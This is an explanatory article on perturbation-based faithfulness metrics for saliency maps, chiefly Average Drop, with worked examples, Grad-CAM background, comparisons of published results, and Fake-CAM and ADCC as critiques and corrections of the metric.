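# Perturbation-based metrics for saliency maps: Average Drop, AOPC, IROF and ROAD compared

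## Saliency maps and the idea of testing them by masking

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a number that rates how much it mattered to an image classifier's output. It usually appears as a heatmap, with the highest-rated parts in bright colours. Perturbation-based metrics score such maps by hiding parts of the image, feeding the rest to the classifier and measuring how the output changes. If the map is accurate, hiding the bright parts should disturb the output, and hiding the dark parts should make little difference.

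Several metrics build on this idea. Average Drop compares the classifier's output on the full image with its output when only the highlighted part is visible. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, tracks the output as the most relevant regions are removed one at a time. IROF does the same with whole image segments, groups of adjacent, similar pixels. ROAD fills in the removed pixels so that little trace of the removed area's outline remains.

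### From class scores to confidence

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of an image and returns one score for every class it has learned, for instance each of the 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The scores can be of any size. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the probability of a class $c$ with score $S_c$ as

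$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class being explained. If the scores for dog, cat and car are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax gives dog a confidence of 0.84. If the score for car then rises to 4 and the other scores stay the same, confidence in dog drops to 0.47, even though the evidence for a dog hasn't changed. This matters for masking because masking part of an image can raise the score of an unrelated class.

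### How a class activation map comes about

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's visual pattern occurs. In the networks that Zhou and colleagues used, only two steps separate these grids from the class score. Global average pooling collapses each feature map $A^k$ to a single number by adding up its cells (dividing by the number of cells only changes the scale). The output layer then takes a weighted sum of those numbers, with a weight $w_k^c$ for each feature map and class:

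$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

Swapping the two sums makes the inner sum on the right give one number for each grid cell $(i,j)$. This grid of numbers is the class activation map, or CAM, for class $c$. Its cells add up to the class score, leaving aside a small constant, so each cell holds one location's share of the score. An image has one CAM per class. For a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below it.

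This works only where pooling and a single output layer follow directly on the feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by computing the weights from gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to a cell is the rate at which the score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Grad-CAM takes this gradient for all $Z$ cells of a feature map, using the score before the softmax, and the average becomes the weight:

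$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues want only the locations that count in favour of the class. Negative cells probably belong to other things in the picture, and without the ReLU the maps were worse at locating objects. In a network of the older type, every gradient within feature map $k$ equals $w_k^c$, so their average does too, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as the original CAM apart from the ReLU.

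Both maps start out much smaller than the image. For VGG-16, a widely used classifier, each map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is stretched to full size by bilinear interpolation, a method that blends neighbouring cells smoothly. With the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. The gradual changes between neighbouring pixels therefore come from the interpolation and carry no information about the classifier.

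### Faithful or merely convincing

Saliency maps can be computed in many other ways, and masking tests apply to all of them because the tests need only the finished map and the classifier. The tests are meant to establish faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model used. This differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the map is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached the prediction.

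A saliency map can be faithful even if it highlights parts of an image outside the object, so it should not be marked down for that alone. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) warn, "A heatmap is not a segmentation mask", and illustrate the point with a handwritten 3. A map that covers exactly the strokes of the digit explains little, because those strokes do not suffice to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Much of the evidence lies in the gap on the left, where an 8 would have ink, so a faithful map may well highlight blank paper. The surroundings of an object can matter in the same way.

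A saliency map that looks wrong can be useful because it can reveal a fault in the network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each, and it reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Grad-CAM maps showed that it based its decisions on faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images, so the network had learned to sort by gender. A map centred on the stethoscope would have looked right to more viewers but hidden this fault. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training images, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

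Any check therefore has to run against the classifier itself, with no known correct map for comparison. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that nobody would need to estimate importance if the true importance were available. Masking serves as a substitute. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches in 2,510 images, measured how far the class score moved, and compared the result with their maps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM did better, but both figures are low. Either the maps miss much of what masking detects, or masking itself disturbs the network in ways unrelated to the importance of the masked patch.

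### Keeping, removing, and in what order

The two basic tests got their technical names from work on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that give reasons for their answers, call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With $m$ for the model's confidence, $x$ for the full input and $r$ for the highlighted part, *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives both in one form:

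$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is a removal test that hides the highlighted part of the input and measures how much confidence the model loses. A larger loss means a better score for the map. Sufficiency is a keep test that measures the loss when the model sees only the highlighted part, so a smaller loss is better.

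A map can pass one test and fail the other. If a photograph shows two dogs and the map marks only the left one, showing that dog alone keeps confidence high, but hiding it changes little because the other dog is still visible. The reverse can happen when a classifier has confidence in "bicycle" only if both a wheel and a handlebar are visible. If the map marks only the wheel, hiding the wheel makes that confidence collapse, but so does showing the wheel alone.

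For images, the keep test often uses an explanation map, made by multiplying the image pixel by pixel by its CAM, which darkens the unimportant parts. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) expect the model's confidence to fall somewhat even for a good map, possibly because the context is lost.

Both tests require deciding how much of the image counts as highlighted. One way to avoid this choice is to remove the image bit by bit and plot the classifier's confidence against the share removed, which gives a perturbation curve. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two orders of removal. MoRF (most relevant first) starts with the pixels that the map rates highest, and a good map should make the curve fall steeply. LeRF (least relevant first) starts with the pixels rated lowest, and a good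 map should keep the curve high for as long as possible. MoRF in effect repeats the removal test at every size, while LeRF repeats the keep test, since the part that remains after each step is the part the map rates highest. As the examples of the two dogs and the bicycle suggest, the two orders can disagree, and Rong and colleagues report that methods that do well in one sometimes do poorly in the other.

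### What goes into the hole

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so a masked region can't simply be deleted like a word from a sentence. It has to be filled with something, called the replacement value. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, list the usual choices: black, a random colour, random noise, or a blurred version of the region. They see no clear justification for any of them. Black is popular because inputs near zero are thought to be neutral, but a black square is conspicuous in a daylight photograph. Another option is imputation, which estimates the missing pixels from those that remain.

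Whatever fills the masked areas, a masked photograph is likely to be an out-of-distribution input, an image unlike those on which the classifier trained. Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a picture of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. Its predictions were crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling, all wrong, whether the hidden parts were the most salient, the least salient or random. The network was apparently responding to the mask, since a pattern of black squares resembles a crossword. Over many ImageNet pictures, once black patches covered a quarter of the image, its predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches, can leave out the hidden ones. It classified the masked flatworm as "flatworm" or, at worst, "sea slug".

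Hooker and colleagues measured the effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with a constant colour, which reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new copy of the network, trained on images altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The altered images evidently kept most of the information needed for the task, and most of the drop came from their unfamiliar appearance. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained network may rely on different pixels, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 63 percentage points.

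A fall in confidence is therefore evidence for a map only if it is larger than the fall caused by removing regions in random order, which serves as the random baseline. In the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues, three well-known gradient-based methods did no better than random. Jain and colleagues ran a related check, without retraining, on LIME, which rates regions by switching them on and off. On ResNet-50, hiding the regions that LIME rated highest changed the prediction about as often as hiding random ones. On the vision transformer, which could drop the hidden patches, LIME clearly beat random. A poor result against the baseline can therefore also be caused by the masking.

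### A four-region example

A small example with invented numbers lets us compute every metric by hand. The image has four regions: a dog's head (A), the dog's body (B), a leash (C) and the sky (D). The table gives the classifier's confidence in "dog" when only the named regions are visible. We assume the replacement value is neutral, so hiding a region removes what it showed and adds nothing.

| Visible regions | Confidence in "dog" |
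|---|---|
| none | 0.02 |
| A (head) | 0.70 |
| B (body) | 0.55 |
| C (leash) | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.85 |
| B and C | 0.70 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

Region D adds nothing to any combination, so the full image also scores 0.90.

Saliency map P ranks the regions in the order A, C, B, D, and map Q ranks them A, B, C, D. Both maps put the head first and the sky last, and differ only on whether the leash or the body comes second. Most people would probably prefer Q, which ranks the whole dog above the leash, but that is a judgement of plausibility.

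The table supports either ranking, so it does not settle which of the two maps is better. On its own, the body raises confidence to 0.55 and the leash only to 0.10. When the head is already visible, the leash raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.85 and the body only to 0.80. The contributions are also not additive. Shown singly, A, B and C raise confidence above that of the empty image by a total of 1.29, but shown together they raise it by 0.88. Jacovi and Goldberg identify independence between the parts of an input as an assumption behind reading heatmaps as faithful, though they do not necessarily endorse it. This assumption fails here because the value of the leash depends on whether the head is visible, which a single ranking cannot show.

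## Average Drop: confidence when only the highlighted part is shown

Average Drop measures the average percentage of its confidence that a classifier loses when it is given an image's explanation map instead of the image. It is a keep test, so a lower score is better. Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced it, along with % Increase in Confidence and Win %, to test their own method, Grad-CAM++. According to them, researchers had until then judged such maps mainly by asking people or by measuring how well the maps located objects, neither of which establishes faithfulness.

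### The procedure

For each image, the test takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image $I$ and note the predicted class $c$ and the confidence $Y$ in that class.
2. Compute the CAM for class $c$ and enlarge it to the size of the image, with values between 0 and 1. Call the result $L$.
3. Multiply the two pixel by pixel to get the explanation map $E = L \circ I$.
4. Run the classifier on $E$ and note its confidence $O$ in the same class $c$.

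The share of confidence lost on one image is $\max(0, Y - O)/Y$. Averaged over $N$ images and given in percent, this becomes

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

The Grad-CAM++ paper describes Average Drop as an average over the whole dataset, but its printed formula omits the division by $N$. Taken literally, the formula could reach five million percent on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) has the same omission. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (2026) include the division.

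### A dimmed image

The mask in step 3 is graded. Lucas and colleagues specify that the same weight multiplies the red, green and blue values of a pixel. With a weight of 0.5, a pixel with the values 200, 120 and 80 becomes 100, 60 and 40, which is the same hue at half the brightness. The classifier therefore receives the whole picture, dimmed everywhere except at the map's peak. Only pixels with a weight of exactly 0 disappear, and what replaces them depends on the code. Image pipelines usually subtract the dataset's mean colour before the image reaches the classifier. If the multiplication comes after that step, a weight of 0 gives the mean colour, and if it comes before, the pixel turns black.

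With a graded mask, Average Drop depends on the map's values as well as their order. Squaring every weight keeps the pixels in the same order but lowers a weight of 0.5 to 0.25, which darkens the explanation map. Average Drop would probably get worse, while a perturbation curve would stay the same because it uses only the order.

Scaling the map can also go wrong. To scale a map to between 0 and 1, Lucas and colleagues subtract its minimum and divide by the difference between its maximum and minimum, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ to prevent division by zero. If that difference is smaller than $\varepsilon$, even the brightest pixel of the scaled map stays below 0.5. They found such "dark heatmaps" with Grad-CAM on images where the classifier's confidence was close to 1. At that confidence, small changes hardly affect the softmax output, so its gradients almost vanish. A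 nearly black explanation map would cause a large drop even if the saliency map had the right shape. Taking the gradients from the score before the softmax, as Grad-CAM's original definition does, avoids this cause of dark maps.

### Worked examples

In an example from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the classifier's confidence is 0.8 on the full image and 0.4 on the explanation map, so the drop is 50%. Suppose that on a second image the confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The difference $Y - O$ is then −0.4, which the maximum in the formula replaces with 0, so the Average Drop over the two images is 25%.

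Without the maximum, the second image would count as −80% and the average would be −15%. The classifier would appear more confident on explanation maps than on full images, although it lost half its confidence on one of the two images. A larger rise, from 0.05 to 0.90, would count as −1,700% and cancel out 17 images on which the classifier lost all its confidence. With the maximum, every image contributes between 0% and 100%.

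In the four-region example, the table lists confidences only for regions that are fully visible or fully hidden, so this test keeps each map's top two regions at full brightness and hides the rest. Confidence is 0.90 on the full image, 0.85 with Map P's top two regions (the head and the leash), and 0.80 with Map Q's (the head and the body).

$$\text{P: } \frac{0.90-0.85}{0.90} = 5.6\% \qquad \text{Q: } \frac{0.90-0.80}{0.90} = 11.1\%$$

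P scores better, but only when exactly two regions are kept. With only the top region visible, both maps show the head and score 22.2%, and with the top three visible, both score 0%. A graded mask needs no cut-off, but its result depends on how steeply the map's values fall from the peak.

### Images of low confidence

Dividing by $Y$ turns an absolute loss into a relative one. Suppose confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.80 on one image and from 0.10 to 0.02 on another. The losses are similar, 0.10 and 0.08, but they count as 11.1% and 80%. The average of 45.6% comes mostly from the second image, where the classifier had little confidence to begin with. Without the division, that image would hardly affect the score, because an image that starts at 0.10 can never lose more than 0.10. But the division also means that small fluctuations on low-confidence images can count as much as a collapse on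 high-confidence ones.

Lucas and colleagues checked whether the metric depends on the predicted probability. They used VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, and 12,525 ImageNet images that it classified correctly, each with one marked object covering less than half the picture. They sorted the images by predicted probability and averaged the metrics over a sliding window of 1,000 images, so each point on the curve compares the methods at similar confidence. They report that Grad-CAM did best at the last convolutional block and that their own method did slightly better than Grad-CAM, apparently at the block before it. They do not discuss the effect of dividing by $Y$, and they publish the results as curves without numerical values for each confidence level. Their design is still useful because a single average cannot show whether a method owes its score to images on which the classifier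 was unsure.

The choice of class affects how many images make the ratio unstable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the class that the network predicts. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct class, even when the network predicts another. On a misclassified image, confidence in the correct class can be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the ratio very unstable. Lucas and colleagues keep only correctly classified images, so the predicted class and the correct class are always the same.

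### Increase in Confidence and Win %

Since Average Drop treats every rise in confidence as 0, Chattopadhyay and colleagues count the rises separately:

$$\text{Increase in Confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_i < O_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the metric is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. Higher is better, because an object's surroundings sometimes lower the classifier's confidence, and a good map removes them. Confidence rises for one of the two images above, which gives 50%. The size of the rise does not matter, so a change from 0.50 to 0.51 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.99. An image that starts at 0.98 has little room to rise, so this metric too depends on the classifier's initial confidence. Some later papers, including *JAFAR* (2025), add a metric called Average Gain, which measures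 the size of the improvement.

Win % is the percentage of images on which one method's explanation map causes a smaller fall in confidence than another's. It is therefore meaningful only when the other method is named, and it ignores the size of the difference. In the four-region example, no combination of regions gives a confidence above 0.90, so both maps have an Increase in Confidence of 0%. P has a Win % of 100% because it causes the smaller fall on the only image.

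### The original experiments

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its gradient averaged over all cells, so a visual pattern that covers few cells gets a small weight. In an invented example by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, three feature maps with 15, 4 and 2 active cells out of 80 receive the weights 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller patterns fade from the final map. Grad-CAM++ instead uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which gives all three patterns equal weight in this example. Its maps tend to cover more of an object, and more of the objects when there are several.

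The main experiments used VGG-16 on ImageNet and on PASCAL VOC 2007, a smaller set of photographs for which the researchers retrained the network. An appendix adds AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, and ResNet-50. Another test used C3D, a video classifier, on 3,000 sports clips. Each pair in the table lists the figure for Grad-CAM++ first and Grad-CAM second.

| Network and data | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Win % of Grad-CAM++ |
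|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75 / 82.86 | 8.24 / 3.16 | 86.56 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 29.16 / 45.82 | 19.76 / 14.38 | 72.79 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 36.84 / 46.56 | 17.05 / 13.42 | 70.72 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 19.53 / 28.54 | 18.96 / 21.43 | 61.47 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90 / 30.36 | 22.16 / 22.11 | 60.51 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 16.19 / 20.86 | 19.52 / 21.99 | 58.61 |
| C3D, sports videos | 59.79 / 95.26 | 6.68 / 0.84 | 94.09 |

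Grad-CAM++ has the lower Average Drop in every row, but the table does not fully support the claim that it is better overall. On VOC 2007 with VGG-16, Grad-CAM raised the classifier's confidence on 21.43% of the images, against 18.96% for Grad-CAM++, yet Chattopadhyay and colleagues present these results as further support for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM also raised confidence more often with ResNet-50. This is possibly because its narrower maps remove distracting surroundings more often, but lower confidence more when they cut into something the classifier relies on. The Win % figures for VGG-16 on VOC, 39.44 for Grad-CAM and 61.47 for Grad-CAM++, add up to 100.91, so one of them is probably a misprint.

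The advantage on ImageNet shrinks from 20 percentage points with AlexNet to 10 with VGG-16 and 1.5 with ResNet-50. Scores for both methods also improve in that order, which matches the order of the networks' accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed this and suggest that the metric might help find networks that generalise better. A simpler explanation is that darkening an image affects some networks less than others. Either way, Average Drop depends on the network as well as the map, so scores from different networks are not comparable.

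Another experiment shows that the two metrics are only loosely related. When the researchers let negative gradients into the weights of Grad-CAM++, its Average Drop on VOC 2007 with VGG-16 rose from 19.53 to 32.43, worse than Grad-CAM's. Increase in Confidence, the share of images with increased confidence, barely changed, from 18.96% to 19.12%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested whether Grad-CAM++ did well only because its maps highlight a larger area. They replaced the graded mask with one that shows the top-rated pixels at full brightness and hides the rest, so that both methods keep the same share of the image. They varied that share and plotted the model's confidence relative to its confidence on the full image. Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM at every share. This is better evidence for Grad-CAM++'s ranking of the pixels than the main results, which use the graded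 mask and don't control for area.

### Different procedures under the same name

Later papers have changed almost every step of this procedure, often while keeping the name. *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) makes a small change by leaving out the maximum, so rises in confidence count as negative drops. On ImageNet it reports 17.94 for Grad-CAM and 18.44 for Grad-CAM++, the reverse of the original order. Leaving out the maximum lowers scores, but it is unclear whether this explains the reversal, since other settings may differ too. *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation* (2025) describes the masked image as including only the pixels that the method scored highly, which suggests that it removes the other pixels instead of dimming the image as the original does.

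The variant in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *G-CAME*, turns the test around. They explain object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them, and they measure confidence as the class score multiplied by the overlap between the boxes found before and after masking. The formula for the drop is the one above. The masked image, however, is

$$\tilde{I} = I \odot (1 - M) + \mu M$$

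where $\mu$ is the mean value of the image and $M$ is the saliency map with everything outside its top 20% of pixels set to 0. Where $M$ is 1, the original pixel vanishes and the mean takes its place. Where $M$ is 0, the pixel stays as it was. The equation therefore hides the highlighted part and shows the rest, which makes this a removal test. The surrounding text first speaks of using the explanation as the input, which would be a keep test, and then of removing the important regions. The results table settles the matter, since it marks higher values as better.

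In that table, G-CAME scores 36.8 and D-RISE, which rates regions by masking the image at random, scores 42.3. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D-RISE performs better. A reader who assumed the usual meaning of Average Drop, where lower is better, would conclude that G-CAME does.

Reversing the direction can also change which of two maps scores better, even though the formula and the maps stay the same. In the four-region example, hiding the top two regions of map P leaves the body and the sky, with a confidence of 0.55 and a drop of 38.9%. Hiding the top two regions of map Q leaves the leash and the sky, with a confidence of 0.10 and a drop of 88.9%. A larger drop is better in a removal test, so Q scores better here, whereas P scored better in the keep test.

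Similar names add to the confusion. *CASE* (2025) reports an average "confidence drop" after removing the most salient pixels, and there higher is better. *Finer-CAM* (2025) defines a "relative confidence drop", also after masking the most activated pixels. It takes the fall in confidence for the target class and subtracts the fall for the most similar class:

$$RD = (p^c - p^c_*) - (p^d - p^d_*)$$

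Here $p^c$ and $p^d$ are the confidences in the target class and the similar class, and the star marks the values after masking. A large value means that the map highlights what distinguishes the two classes, such as two closely related species of bird. The word "relative" refers to this comparison between classes, not to dividing by the original confidence.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Average Drop remains a standard measure for evaluating new CAM methods. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) lists it among the main perturbation metrics and notes that papers following Score-CAM use it widely. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the classifier's confidence when that map masks the image. Average Drop is also used beyond its original purpose. *GMAR* (2025) applies it to attention maps from vision transformers, and *Towards interpretable AI with quantum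 annealing feature selection* uses it to check whether a small selection of feature maps explains a prediction as well as the full set does.

Two papers from 2026 give detailed results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same network and dataset as in one of the original experiments. Dekdegue and colleagues propose Fusion-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, by Sahar, Madni and colleagues, proposes ADAPT-CAM, which sets its parameters separately for every image. XGrad-CAM, in the table below, is another variant of Grad-CAM with different weights.

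| Average Drop, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Dekdegue and colleagues | Sahar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.4 | 26.3 | 54.1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.9 | 23.6 | 41.2 |
| XGrad-CAM | – | 22.5 | 64.9 |
| Score-CAM | – | 20.1 | 48.9 |
| The paper's new method | – | 13.3 (Fusion-CAM) | 19.1 (ADAPT-CAM) |

Grad-CAM's score in the last column is about twice its score in the middle one. The image samples differ, and so does the class being scored, since Sahar and colleagues use the predicted class. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap, so unreported details of the masking or the network may also contribute. The ranking also changes. XGrad-CAM scores better than Grad-CAM in the middle column but almost 11 points worse in the last, and the order of Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ reverses. A score from one paper therefore cannot serve as a baseline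 in another.

Even within one paper, the order of the methods can depend on the images. Sahar and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on both ImageNet and a collection of flower photographs. On the flowers, Grad-CAM scored 33.0 and Grad-CAM++ scored 46.4, the reverse of their order on ImageNet. Scores also depend on the network. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's Average Drop was 30.7 with ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, and 13.2 with DINOv2, a transformer that learned its features from unlabelled images.

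Sahar and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet images and reported standard errors, which indicate how far a sample average is likely to be off. With ViT-B/16, ADAPT-CAM scored 19.2 with a standard error of 1.7. The next best method, RISE, which builds its maps from randomly masked images, scored 20.2 with a standard error of 0.8. Given these standard errors, the one-point lead means little. ADAPT-CAM's lead on ResNet-50, 19.1 against 41.2 for the next best method, is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

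Fusion-CAM's good result needs a different caution, because the method builds its maps using almost the same procedure as Average Drop. To weight its two source maps, it multiplies the image by each map, runs the classifier and compares the class score with that of a black image. Score-CAM also builds its maps this way, so both methods have an advantage on this metric that Grad-CAM lacks. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* goes further by optimising evaluation metrics directly to construct formulas for saliency maps. A low Average Drop for such a map confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score for a map built without the metric.

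On DenseNet-121, another convolutional classifier, ADAPT-CAM has a much better Average Drop than Grad-CAM++ (16.8 against 38.9) but is almost level with it on insertion and deletion. These two metrics add or remove pixels in order of their rating and take the area under the confidence curve. ADAPT-CAM's insertion score is 0.582 against 0.578, where higher is better, and its deletion score is 0.089 against 0.094, where lower is better. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, whereas Average Drop also depends on how bright the map leaves the image. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and scores a perfect 0, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out. Much of ADAPT-CAM's lead in Average Drop could therefore come from how much of the image its maps leave visible.

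## Why Average Drop favours large maps, and proposed corrections

Average Drop does not penalise a saliency map for covering a large area. A map that leaves the whole image visible gets a perfect score, even though it fails to pick out the parts of the image that mattered.

In the four-region example, maps P and Q both reach a drop of 0% once they keep A, B and C. A larger area can even make up for a bad ranking. If a map R ranks the sky first and the head last, its top three regions are the sky, the body and the leash. Keeping those three gives a confidence of 0.70 and a drop of 22.2%, the same score P and Q get by showing only the head.

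A method can get a good Average Drop score simply by producing wide, bright maps. A larger map does not lower the drop on every image, however, because an object's surroundings sometimes reduce the model's confidence.

### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built such a method to expose the problem. The map of their Fake-CAM is 1 at every pixel except the top-left one, where it is 0. It is the same for every image and every class. (The paper describes it as a sum of feature maps with equal weights. Taken literally, that would give the average feature map, but the published scores fit the nearly constant map.)

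Across all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, Fake-CAM's Average Drop was 0.15% on VGG-16 and 0.38% on ResNet-50. Score-CAM, the best of the several real methods tested, scored 26.13% and 8.61%.

Fake-CAM also did well on Increase in Confidence, with 45.51% on VGG-16 and 47.54% on ResNet-50. Both figures are near 50% because blacking out one corner pixel moves the confidence very slightly up or down, and the metric counts every rise, however small. Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both metrics with all six networks they tested. Their results support this for Average Drop but not for Increase in Confidence, where Score-CAM reached 47.93% on ResNet-101 and Fake-CAM 43.98%.

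On VGG-16, Fake-CAM's deletion score was 32.87, where lower is better, while every real method scored below 12. Fake-CAM does badly because a nearly constant map gives insertion and deletion no useful order in which to add or remove pixels. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (Pham, 2023) incorrectly credits this work with showing that these metrics are easy to manipulate too.

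No one would use Fake-CAM in practice, so it matters more whether real methods benefit from the same weakness. Poppi and colleagues report the average value of each method's maps, which they call complexity. On ResNet-50 it was 22% for Grad-CAM and 44% for Grad-CAM++, so the Grad-CAM++ maps left the image about twice as bright. Average Drop was 32.99% for Grad-CAM and 12.82% for Grad-CAM++. Area and brightness could explain much of that gain, but they cannot explain all differences between methods. On VGG-16, Score-CAM had darker maps than Grad-CAM++ (20% against 26%) and still a lower Average Drop (26.13% against 32.88%).

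A map that highlights too much can also be wrong because it includes pixels that don't affect the prediction. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network similar to VGG-16 whose output does not depend on the bottom of the image. They permanently set to zero all connections to the next layer from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps. The remaining rows still take in part of the lower image, so the unused strip is 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image. The network's top-five accuracy was 87.0%. Grad-CAM still highlighted places inside the strip, because it multiplies each feature map by a single weight, even if the later layers use only part of that map.

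Average Drop cannot detect this error. Brightening the strip does not change the information the network can use, so the confidence stays the same and the false highlight does not worsen the score. The sky in the four-region example is a similar case.

### Comparing maps at equal area

A simple remedy is to let every method show the same share of the image, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did in one experiment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) did something close to this when they introduced their method in *Score-CAM*. They blacked out half of the pixels before computing Average Drop on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16. Score-CAM scored 31.5%, Grad-CAM++ 45.5%, RISE 47.0% and Grad-CAM 47.8%.

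The gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is only 2.3 percentage points here, compared with about 10 in the original Grad-CAM++ experiments and 34 in those of Poppi and colleagues. The samples and code differ, but the small gap is consistent with the suspicion that Grad-CAM++ leads partly because its maps are larger. Score-CAM still leads under the limit. The control is incomplete because the remaining pixels can still be brighter in one method's maps than in another's. The 50% limit is also arbitrary, and the four-region example showed that the share of pixels kept can determine which map scores better.

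Another approach builds area into the score. *CAMERAS* (2021) proposes positive map density, which gives a higher score to maps that preserve confidence with fewer pixels. A map with the value 1 everywhere then scores no more than the classifier's ordinary confidence.

### ADCC

The best-known correction is Average DCC, or ADCC, which Poppi and colleagues proposed together with Fake-CAM. They start from the idea that a good map contains the smallest set of pixels that explains the prediction. ADCC combines three measurements, each between 0 and 1:

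- Coherency, $C$, is the similarity between a map and the map that the same method produces when it is given the explanation map as input. It is the Pearson correlation of the two maps, rescaled so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1.
- Complexity, $K$, is the average value of the map. The printed formula gives the sum over all pixels, but the published percentages make sense only after division by the number of pixels.
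- The confidence drop, $D$, is Average Drop, written as a fraction.

High coherency is good, while high complexity and a high drop are bad, so the formula subtracts the last two from 1 and takes the harmonic mean:

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{1-K} + \dfrac{1}{1-D}}$$

For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, coherency is 69.20%, complexity 15.65% and Average Drop 66.42%. The three terms are therefore 0.6920, 0.8435 and 0.3358:

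$$\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{0.6920} + \dfrac{1}{0.8435} + \dfrac{1}{0.3358}} = \frac{3}{1.445 + 1.186 + 2.978} \approx 0.535$$

This is 53.5%, which agrees with the published 53.52. An ordinary average of the three terms would be 62.4%. The harmonic mean is lower because the smallest term has the largest reciprocal, so a method cannot fully offset a large drop with a compact map.

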